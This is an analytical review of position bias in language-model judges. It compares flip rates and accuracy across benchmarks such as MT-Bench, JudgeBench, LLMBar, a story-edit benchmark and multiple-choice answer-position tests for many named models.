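The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on the governance of new technology, tested more recent models in 2025. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports that eight models together chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. If the tests balanced the order of the answers, swapping them must have changed the verdict for at least 22% of pairs on average. Replacing the labels with neutral ones such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4–7 percentage points, so the labels caused part of it. With the labels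 "(A)" and "(B)", telling the models to avoid position bias made them favour the second option even more. Padolsey found such biases in both small models and larger reasoning models, but gives no breakdown by model, so the larger ones may have been less biased.

These studies give good evidence that judges reverse themselves more often on close pairs, and that some stronger judges, such as GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5, do so less often on the same pairs. They don't show whether the stronger judges had a weaker position preference or distinguished better between the answers, because the flip rate in the simple model depends only on the ratio of position preference to sensitivity to differences between answers. They also don show whether reversals on close pairs happen because judges miss a real difference or because neither answer is better, since none of the studies compared pairs that have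 a verifiably better answer that is hard to identify with pairs that have no better answer.

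## Twenty-one judges on preference and correctness benchmarks, 2026

Norman and colleagues came closer to that comparison in 2026. They tested the same judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences as the standard, and on JudgeBench, where one answer is right and the other wrong. Over five weeks in March and April, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026, using one prompt template and temperature 0 throughout. Some of the judgments came from a third benchmark, RewardBench, but the team measured flip rates only on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

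### Human preference and objective correctness

The MT-Bench answers came from six models of very unequal strength, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which answers were better, with ties allowed. With ties excluded, two people agreed 81% of the time, and the 2026 judges agreed with the human votes about as often (79–85%). A more capable judge therefore has little room to score higher on this benchmark.

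JudgeBench's 350 pairs come from college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to 96.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a judge reverses its choice when the answers are swapped, ambiguity can't be the reason unless the label is faulty, because one answer is better and the judge chose the other in one of the two orders.

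MT-Bench and JudgeBench differ in more than difficulty. Many MT-Bench pairs are lopsided because they set a strong model against a weak one. In the original study, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal. JudgeBench has no such mismatches, since GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. The subjects also differ. In the early experiments, judges reversed themselves less often on mathematics and coding than on writing, which suggests that JudgeBench's subjects should make verdicts more consistent. A higher flip rate on JudgeBench is evidence that something about its pairs makes judges less consistent, but it doesn't show that the difficulty of the questions is the cause.

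### Flip rates on the two benchmarks

Norman and colleagues report a median flip rate of 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, where judges could call ties, they count any change of verdict as a flip, including one from a win to a tie. The table gives results for 12 judges. The accuracy figures leave out ties.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench flip rate | JudgeBench flip rate | JudgeBench accuracy |
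|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 7.8% | 18.1% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 7.4% | 14.6% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
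| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 69.6% |
| Minimax M2.7 | March 2026 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 86.8% |

Ten of the 17 judges in Norman and colleagues' appendix flipped at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench: the seven in the table above, plus GLM-5, GPT-oss 120B and DeepSeek V3.2. Their main text reports seven of 16. It seems to leave out Claude Sonnet 4, because the average test-retest scores given there match the appendix only without that judge, but the count would still be nine. They may have counted only judges whose flip rate at least doubled, of which there are seven. The main text names two judges that flipped less often on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but omits GPT-5.4 and Minimax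 M2.7, whose flip rates were slightly lower there.

The appendix also allows a comparison by age, since six of the 17 judges came out by May 2025 and eleven from August 2025 onwards. On JudgeBench, the median flip rate was 23.6% for the older group and 12.1% for the newer one. On MT-Bench, the medians were almost the same, at 10.0% and 9.5%. The groups contain different mixtures of large and small models, so age may not explain the difference on JudgeBench. Still, the pattern is consistent with newer models being better at finding right answers but no steadier on questions of preference.

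Part of the rise on JudgeBench comes from variation between runs. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times and recorded how often a run matched the most common verdict. This rate limits how often two runs can disagree, as does the similar measure used by Shi and colleagues. Two runs of GPT-4.1 can disagree at most 5% of the time on MT-Bench and 13% on JudgeBench, while its flip rates are 8% and 18%. Much of its inconsistency on JudgeBench could therefore appear without any change of order. For GPT-4o-mini, the limit on JudgeBench is 12%, far below its flip rate of 38%, so order clearly mattered there.

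### Steadier verdicts and better ones

On JudgeBench, accuracy and the flip rate are partly the same measurement. A judge that reverses itself is right in one order and wrong in the other, so if it calls no ties,

accuracy = share of pairs right in both orders + ½ × flip rate

With an accuracy of 67.6%, GPT-4o-mini therefore judged about 49% of pairs correctly in both orders and 13% wrongly in both, and reversed its verdict on the other 38%. The 49% is close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues found for the same model with another prompt, when they counted every reversal as an error. A judge that guessed independently in each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, though Tan and colleagues treated 50% as the score for random guessing. A score near 50% on their scale can thus reflect some real skill combined with many reversals.

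GPT-5.4-mini flipped about half as often as GPT-4o-mini, but its accuracy was only two percentage points higher. By the same breakdown, it judged about 60% of pairs correctly in both orders, up from 49% for GPT-4o-mini, and about 21% wrongly in both, up from 13%. These shares are approximate because Norman and colleagues measured accuracy and flips in separate runs. In the simple model from earlier, a judge's consistency would rise much more than its accuracy if it responded more strongly to features of the answers that have little to do with correctness.

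### Was JudgeBench hard for the best judges?

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest flip rates on both benchmarks, and their rates were lower still on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues take this as a sign that some current systems judge harder items more consistently than easier ones. But JudgeBench was not hard for these two judges, which were right about 96% of the time on it. It was hard for GPT-4o, whose mixed record on the questions determined which ones were included.

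The accuracy figures slightly overstate the judges' performance because they leave out ties. Gemini's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.841. An accuracy of 96.4% on evenly split labels should give a kappa of about 0.93, so Gemini probably called a tie or gave no usable verdict on about one pair in 20. Counting those as failures, it was right on roughly 92% of pairs.

The drop in their flip rates also reflects very few pairs. Gemini's rate of 2.0% is seven reversals in 350 pairs, and Opus's 2.2% is about eight. At their MT-Bench rates they would have had 12 or 13, a difference that chance could produce. Two runs in the same order could disagree on up to 2.8% of JudgeBench pairs for Opus and up to 2.2% for Gemini, so neither judge shows a clear effect of order there. These judges now make too few errors for the benchmark to show how they behave when they can't find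 the answer (a ceiling effect).

Some of the judges' remaining errors may come from wrong benchmark labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench, for items on which abler models were less likely to agree with the official label. They used the answers of 114 models and a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability together with the properties of each item. GPT-5.4, after weighing the assessments of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. Land and Bikel traced some of the errors to the answer key of MMLU-Pro, the exam collection that supplied 154 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. If a label is wrong, a judge that picks the correct answer in both orders is counted as consistently wrong.

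A fair test of Opus or Gemini would need pairs that are hard for them. Tan and colleagues showed how to make such pairs when they rebuilt their benchmark with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. They also found that a model's score as a judge was usually close to its score at solving the same problems. Applying the same procedure to questions that Opus 4.6 answers correctly only some of the time would show whether it still judges consistently when the pairs are hard for it.

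GPT-5.4 and Minimax M2.7 are more informative exceptions because they still made many mistakes on JudgeBench. Their flip rates were only 1 and 2.5 percentage points lower there than on MT-Bench, differences that can't be distinguished from no change with 350 pairs. So a judge can make many mistakes on JudgeBench without reversing its verdicts more often than it does on MT-Bench.

### From one generation to the next

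Comparing successive models from one company removes some of the differences between judges. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, released 11 months later, the flip rate fell from 18.1% to 10.5% on JudgeBench but rose from 7.8% to 11.4% on MT-Bench. The rise is almost 90 more reversals among 2,391 comparisons, which is probably too many for chance, though the comparisons are not independent because they share only 80 questions. GPT-5.4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench was no worse than GPT-4.1's. GPT-5.4 seems to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming steadier on questions of taste. Either a stronger position preference or a change in how readily it calls ties would explain this.

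Anthropic's models improved on both benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped a little over half as often as Claude Sonnet 4, which was released nine months earlier at the same price. The flip rate fell from 7.4% to 4.1% on MT-Bench and from 14.6% to 8.5% on JudgeBench. These results show no sign of a trade-off between correctness and stability on open-ended questions, so GPT-5.4's higher flip rate on MT-Bench isn't a necessary result of progress.

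Norman and colleagues also published a measure of position bias, calculated only on MT-Bench, that was meant to show how far the share of verdicts favoring the first-shown answer is from one half. Among OpenAI's main models, this measure rose with each generation, and JudgeBench accuracy also rose.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 66.7% |
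| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 96.4% |

The change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much, but the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 is larger, and the scores of Google's Pro models moved the same way. The measure ignores the direction of bias, so GPT-5.4 may also lean the opposite way from GPT-4.1. Three judges designed for reasoning were each predicted to score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094.

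That result provides little evidence about reasoning, which Norman and colleagues suppressed more in some models than in others. They set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to none, allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 reasoning tokens, and list no setting that turned off reasoning in Minimax M2.7. This may have hurt GPT-5.4 more than its rivals, and more than GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning mode. The comparison between the two Claude Sonnet models is fairer, since extended reasoning is off by default in both.

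### Repeatable but biased judges

The two judges with the largest position bias, Qwen 3 8B (0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125), were also the two most repeatable on MT-Bench. Their test-retest scores were 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Two runs of Qwen with the answers in the same order could disagree on at most 1% of pairs, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures are about 1% and 12.2%. Both judges resemble the invented judge R in milder form.

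Qwen's pattern was more extreme on JudgeBench. Repeated runs disagreed on at most 3% of pairs, but swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 36.7%. Independent noise can't produce such a difference, so Qwen's choice depended on the order for more than a third of pairs with a known right answer. This is the study's clearest evidence that position can decide verdicts on difficult comparisons, but it comes from a small model with the lowest accuracy of any judge in the table.

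Norman and colleagues list the combination of high repeatability and strong bias among their confirmed predictions. They recorded this prediction in mid-April, after testing Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and based their predictions on patterns in that data. The finding accurately describes those two judges, but none of the ten judges whose repeatability they tested later showed the same combination, so it was not a successful forecast about new models.

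The position-bias figures are also hard to reconcile with the flip rates. If a judge never calls a tie, the share of its verdicts that favor the first-shown answer can differ from one half by at most half its flip rate. Qwen's bias of 0.192 would therefore require at least 38% of its MT-Bench verdicts to flip, twice the published 18.9%. Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

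Ties might explain the discrepancy. A judge with no preference for either position that called a tie in 20% of its verdicts would pick each answer 40% of the time. If the calculation kept ties in the total, this judge would appear to have a bias of 0.10. Alternatively, the published figure might be the full difference between the two kinds of reversal, *a* − *b*, rather than the half given by the stated formula. That would fit the numbers well, because no judge's position bias exceeds its flip rate by more than 0.006. If this second explanation is correct, the ranking of the judges stands, and nearly all of Qwen's reversals favoured the same position. If ties are responsible, a judge could seem more biased than another only because it calls more ties. The rise in position bias from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is therefore weaker evidence than the flip rates.

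A low position-bias figure can also be misleading, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. This apparently happened with Minimax M2.7, which had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of the items in the same benchmark, almost as often as Qwen. Up to 11% of its verdicts could also change between two identical runs. Norman and colleagues published no position-bias figures for JudgeBench, so for most judges it is unknown whether the extra reversals there favoured one position.

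All these results also depend on a single prompt template. The prompt mattered a lot in the 2023 tests, so a different one could move some of these models up or down the ranking.

### Larger models and later releases

A second study, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), looked separately at larger models and newer releases as ways of getting a stronger judge. It tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. It measured flips on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. As in JudgeBench, every pair has a correct choice, here the answer that follows the user's instructions better.

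The smallest Qwen3 model flipped on 32.0% of pairs, compared with 11.7–14.7% for the MiniMax releases. Its accuracy was 46.3%. If it did about equally well in each order, it was right both times on roughly 30% of pairs and wrong both times on 38%, so its stable verdicts were wrong more often than right. This can happen on a benchmark built to make the worse answer look attractive.

Across the eight judges, more accurate judges flipped less often, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate. Yang and colleagues present this as an association and claim no mechanism. Some of the correlation follows from arithmetic, because a judge that flips on 32% of pairs can't average more than 84% accuracy over the two orders. The four MiniMax models also had similar flip rates, so the correlation comes largely from the difference between them and the weakest Qwen3 models.

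Later MiniMax releases brought no clear improvement. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next on any of the three pairwise datasets, and none of the differences was statistically significant. M2.7, the newest release, had the highest flip rate of the four, at 14.7%. It flipped on only about 13 more pairs than the release with the lowest rate, too few to show that it was worse. Norman and colleagues found flip rates of 15.6% and 18.1% for M2.7, so its instability is not limited to one benchmark or one prompt.

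Size helped mainly among the smallest models. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. It also produced a reliable gain on a sample of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. No later step made a significant difference after Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. On PandaLM, another set of human preferences, the 32-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the smallest one (76.9% against 77.9%). Yang and colleagues did not test the differences in flip rate in the same way.

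Stronger judges were also more consistent in two other ways. Their verdicts on LLMBar changed less when Yang and colleagues reworded the prompt, and they were less susceptible to harmless padding added to an answer. The score for susceptibility to padding fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which is still well above zero. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict, but a judge can show a weak correlation across ordinary answers and still be affected by padding.

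Taking the majority verdict from several runs did not make up for a weak judge. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, even though Yang and colleagues raised the temperature to vary the votes more. The model mostly repeated the same mistakes, and a majority vote can remove only errors that change from run to run.

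## Close choices between two story edits, and evidence shown in different orders

Judges flip far more often when the two texts are almost the same. The midnight bakery example comes from a benchmark that Mazur published on GitHub in April 2026. Among pairs for which a judge named a winner in both orders, the median flip rate was about 45%. That is roughly five times the median that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench.

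### Two edits of the same story

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each make the same limited change to a short story, producing two versions that differ only in small ways. The benchmark has 193 such pairs. A judge reads both versions, rates each from 1 to 7, and then picks the better one, calls a tie or answers that it has too little information. It doesn't see the editing request, so it can't reward the version that followed it more closely. A second prompt shows the same versions in the opposite order. *Ingest* (2026), a set of independent notes on the April data, counts only four refusals in 10,422 responses, so missing verdicts don't explain the results.

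The midnight bakery pair is one of the most order-sensitive. Of the judges that named a winner both times, 87.5% switched to the other version when the order was reversed, which would be 21 out of 24. That is far more than guessing would produce, so most of them must have chosen by position, as GPT-5.4 did when it answered "1" to both prompts.

By June 2026, the benchmark covered 36 models, up from 27. The median flip rate was 41.3%, down from 44.8%, and the average first-shown share was 64.3%, up from 63.3%. Neither difference shows a trend, because the set of models changed. Unbiased guessing could explain the median flip rate but not the first-shown share.

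In the April results, coming first also added an average of 0.26 points to a story's rating. In the simple model, this is a rough estimate of the average bonus *b* on the judges' rating scale. The judges give their ratings before their choice, which suggests that order affects how good each story seems to them. But a model that reasons before it answers could also pick a winner first and then choose ratings to match.

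### Newer models and their predecessors

The June results include several models from the same product lines.

| Older model | Flip rate | Newer model | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | GPT-5.5 | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.7% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.3% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.9% | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 72.5% |

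The flip rate fell in two of the five comparisons and rose in three. With at most 193 pairs per judge, chance can produce differences of up to about 10 percentage points. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 may therefore be due to chance, and the fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is borderline. The other three changes are probably real.

The large improvement in OpenAI's model and the large decline in DeepSeek's partly reflect where each started. In April, GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate of any model, while DeepSeek V3.2 was one of two that Mazur singled out for flipping rarely and still picking a winner on most pairs. Both successors came within about three percentage points of the June median. Successors of extreme models would tend to land near the middle if flip rates on such close pairs depended mostly on accidents of training rather than general ability. Mistral Medium 3.1 also started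 well above the median, but its successor was even further from it.

Reasoning had no consistent effect either. Within the GPT-5.4, Claude, Grok and Gemma families, models with reasoning flipped less often in some comparisons and more often in others. GPT-5.4's 66.3% flip rate came from a run with high reasoning effort. The April results also included GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which must have flipped less often because no other entry had as high a rate. *Ingest* notes that changing the reasoning setting sometimes mattered more than changing model families. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ran at different settings, so the fall from 66.3% to 44.4% can't be attributed to the new release alone.

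More reasoning could help a judge notice a real difference between the stories, but it could also lead the judge to pick a winner where it would otherwise have called a tie. The flip rate would then include more pairs that the judge can barely tell apart, so it could rise even if the judge's position bias stayed the same.

### How ties change the comparison

Claude Opus 4.6 named a winner in both orders on 60.1% of pairs, and Opus 4.7 did so on 94.8%. These figures and the flip rates together give the number of pairs with each outcome.

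| Outcome | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders | 81 | 114 |
| Different winner after the swap | 35 | 69 |
| No winner in at least one order | 77 | 10 |

Opus 4.7 flipped on 34 more pairs than Opus 4.6, but it also chose the same winner twice on 33 more. If it judged the 116 pairs that Opus 4.6 had decided just as Opus 4.6 did, then it flipped on about half of the 67 additional pairs it decided, which is the rate guessing would produce. Its higher flip rate could therefore come entirely from calling fewer ties.

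Another way to compare the two models fairly is to assume that each would flip on half of the pairs it left undecided, which would make their flip rates 38.1% and 38.3%. These figures are only illustrative, because a judge with a strong position preference would flip on more than half of such pairs. Still, the published rates give no good reason to think that Opus 4.7 was more sensitive to order than Opus 4.6.

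Someone who needs a ranking may prefer Opus 4.7 because it produced more stable winners. But they would have to run every comparison in both orders, because its 69 reversible choices would look the same as its 114 stable ones in a single order.

Ties also explain much of why Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate in the April results, 19.8%. That rate covers only the 106 of 193 pairs (54.9%) for which it named a winner in both orders, and the model flipped on 21 of them. On the other 87 pairs, it called a tie at least once. It called about 116 ties in all, or about 30% of its verdicts, so on about 58 of those pairs it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. If we count these changes as well as the flips, MiMo changed its verdict on about 41% of the 193 pairs.

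For a judge like MiMo, the number of pairs that keep a winner depends heavily on the rule for combining the two verdicts. The rule that Zheng and colleagues used, which keeps a winner only when both orders agree, would keep one on 85 pairs. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* also describes a lenient rule that accepts a winner when the other order gives a tie, which would keep about 143. The additional winners were each named in only one order, and neither rule can recover a winner when the two verdicts contradict each other.

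### Flips towards one position

The first-position lift is the first-shown share minus 50%. In the notation of the ten-pair example, twice the lift is *a* − *b*, and the flip rate is *a* + *b*. Dividing one by the other gives the net share of flips that favour the first position:

(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*) = 2 × lift / flip rate

The result is about 97% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and 26% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. This means that 98 or 99 of every 100 flips by GPT-5.4 favoured the first story, compared with about 63 for Qwen. These figures are approximate because the lift and the flip rate have different denominators, which matters most for judges that call many ties. *Ingest* notes that the published data also include separate counts of flips towards the first and second positions, so an exact calculation is possible.

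Under the logistic rule, a split as uneven as GPT-5.4's implies a *b* of about 2. A judge with that much bias would flip on around 80% of pairs if it had no preference between the edits in any pair. GPT-5.4 flipped on 66.3%, so its preference for one edit was probably strong enough to outweigh the order in some pairs. Qwen's *b* would be only about 0.3, and its flips look more like noise, although an order bias that favors the first position in some pairs and the second in others could produce the same split.

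GPT-5.4 had also edited one of the two stories in every pair. If it had strongly preferred its own edits, it would have picked them in both orders, which would have lowered its flip rate. Any such preference must have been much weaker than the effect of position.

GPT-5.4's lean towards the first option doesn't extend to every task. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare two versions of a chatbot's response that contained advertising. It then estimated how much each judge favoured the version labelled A, after accounting for where the two candidates appeared. GPT-5.4, which had the most flips on the stories, was the only judge whose overall preferences showed no clear lean in either of the benchmark's two conditions. Most of the others favoured Version B, while Llama-4-Maverick favoured Version A. GPT-5.4 may still have flipped in both directions, which *LLMAdBench* measures separately.

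Mistral Large 3 leaned towards the second story in Mazur's benchmark, unlike most of the other judges. *Ingest* asks whether adding such a judge to a panel would offset the others' preference for the first story, but does not test it. Even if this worked on these stories, it might fail on other material, since four of the judges that Brocai and Becker tested switched which position they favoured when the texts changed.

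### Whether there is a better story to find

These pairs probably test ambiguity more than difficulty. Two strong models each made the same small change to the same story, and there is no answer key. A judge that flips on JudgeBench has made a mistake, whereas here the two stories may be equally good. Some pairs could still contain a better version that a careful editor would recognise, but identifying them would require several people to judge the stories independently.

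According to *Fragile Preferences* (2025), position can either break a tie between options that a model values equally or distort a real preference. *Ingest* concludes that position is more than a tie-breaker in Mazur's results. The judges could call a tie but usually named a winner, and their ratings also changed with the order.

Neither point is conclusive. Some models may avoid ties even when they detect no difference. If the ratings are whole numbers, an average bonus of 0.26 could mean that the first story gets one extra point in about a quarter of verdicts, enough to separate two versions that would otherwise tie. Tie-breaking could therefore account for much of the effect. To rule it out, the benchmark would need some pairs with a larger, known quality gap, like those Usami and colleagues built.

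The story test has no human baseline. Mazur believes people are less sensitive to order than these judges, and points to research on survey questions with two possible answers. But those questions are very different from a choice between two nearly identical stories, where people might also flip often.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, because it gave models a task that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. It measured whether answers about men and women in three professions depended on which sex came first. After setting aside the other factors, order explained 0.2% of the variation in people's answers, an effect that was not statistically significant. It explained 11.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.9% for GPT-4o. These percentages may exaggerate the difference between people and models, because repeated answers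 from one model usually vary less than answers from different people, so the same shift makes up a larger share of the variation. The size and direction of a model's order effect also depended heavily on the profession.

Mazur's benchmark is also limited because each judge saw each pair only once in each order. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the flips would have happened if the order had stayed the same. This matters a lot for Qwen3.5-122B but hardly at all for a judge like GPT-5.4, whose flips nearly all go one way.

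*MEDit-Bench* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI systems. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. If the judge called no ties, swapping the order must have changed its choice on at least 35% of comparisons. Two runs in the same order disagreed on only 13–17% of comparisons, so random variation was too small to explain the change.

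But when *MEDit-Bench* compared the judge's preferences with those of people, it always showed the human edit first and took a majority vote of three runs. The vote could reduce random variation, but not the advantage of coming first. Averaged over both orders, the human edits won only about 38% of the time, so they won most comparisons in the fixed order because they were shown first.

Longer texts might make order matter more, because a judge has more to remember and compare. Mazur hadn't tested longer stories when he launched the benchmark, but he suggested that allowing ties removes one reason for length to matter. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in WP-Bench, one of its sets of long texts. Noise alone can't explain a rate that high, so GPT-4o-mini must have relied heavily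 on position. The rate is also about twice the model's flip rate on JudgeBench, but length may not be the cause of the difference, because the data sets and prompts differ in other ways and the rates varied widely between judges.

### The order of evidence

Order can also affect a judge that assesses a single claim. Suppose that a judge reads several pieces of evidence and then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Bayes' rule says how the odds should change. If the pieces are independent once we know whether the claim is true, then

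final odds = initial odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

where each *L* is how many times more likely that piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the evidence should not affect the final odds.

People don't always follow this rule. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises classic research by Hogarth and Einhorn, who showed that people can also give more weight to the earliest evidence (primacy) or the latest (recency), depending on the sequence. It also cites later research in which people gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome.

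Language models can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence when it is presented in a different order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model a few measured points of an unknown function, one at a time, and asked it to predict the rest. The model's final predictions could change with the order of the points, while those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, stayed the same.

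*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) isolated the effect of position more precisely by placing the same short piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten items and filling the other nine places with neutral text in a fixed order. A model that ignored position would give the same probability every time. Qwen3, with or without written reasoning, and two versions of a model called Ibis0 gave the evidence more weight when it came first.

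Tie-breaking can't explain this result, because the list contained no rival option and no opposing evidence. The model's only task was to adjust its estimate in response to one piece of evidence. At least in these models, position can therefore affect how much weight evidence gets, as well as which option is chosen when the choice is close.

Written reasoning slightly reduced the advantage of coming first, by 0.49 decibans for Qwen3 and by 0.45 for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper measures belief in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so a change of 10 decibans is a tenfold change in the odds. Either reduction is about the difference between a probability of 50% and one of 53%. The estimate for Qwen3 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.96.

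When a judge gives its opinion might also matter. Someone can update an estimate after each piece of evidence, or wait until the end and give a single answer. Earlier research suggests that this choice influences whether people show primacy or recency. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether the same holds for language models and found that many models behaved differently from people. An LLM judge normally gives its verdict after reading everything, so results from people who updated as they went along may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

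Cekinmez and colleagues also report that newer models show stronger positional biases than their predecessors. If this holds up, it would be direct evidence against the expectation that order effects shrink as models improve. But the abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, doesn't name the models, give the size of the increase, or specify whether the older and newer models ran at similar reasoning settings. The choice of models can reverse the conclusion. In Mazur's results, going from DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro would support the claim, while going from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would contradict it.

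## Moving the correct answer in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice question has a known right answer, so researchers can move that answer around the list and see whether a model's score changes. The task is related to judging, but the model answers a question itself instead of comparing two responses. It can often work out the answer first and then look for it among the options, whereas a judge must read both responses before it can choose. The options are also shorter, and there are usually four, each with a letter. A preference for the letter A can therefore look the same as a preference for the first position, a limitation that *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges in its own test of this kind.

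We can still learn something about judges from these tests. Skill at solving problems was correlated with skill at judging answers on JudgeBench, and a position preference from a model's design or training could affect both tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, which made 56,168 prompts for each run. They measured position bias as the gap, in percentage points, between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four positions. They either asked for the answer directly or told the model to think step by step, and they tested each approach with and without five worked examples.

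| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
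| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

### Larger models and newer ones

Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger greatly reduces position bias, but their figures support this mainly for the smallest model. With direct answers and no examples, Qwen3-1.7B had the widest gap, at 15.3 points. Among the larger models, the gap was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B use only part of their parameters for each token, so some of that difference in size is nominal. Across the seven models of known size, the rank correlation between size and gap is only −0.36, and it is 0.03 without the smallest model.

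The claim has more support when the models think step by step without examples, where the correlation is −0.85, although all the gaps are small. GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI has not published, doesn't fit the pattern. With step-by-step prompting and five examples, its gap of 8.1 points was the widest of any model. Averaged over the four prompting styles, Qwen3-32B has the narrowest gap, at 3.8 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4.

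The two DeepSeek models allow a comparison between releases, though V4 is also more than twice as large as V3.2. With direct answers, the gap rose from 1.6 points for V3.2 to 8.1 for V4 when the prompt had no examples, but fell from 10.1 to 7.2 when it had five. With step-by-step prompting, the gap also fell in one case and rose slightly in the other. The change from 1.6 to 8.1 is too large to be chance on so many questions, but whether V4 is more or less biased than V3.2 depends on the prompt.

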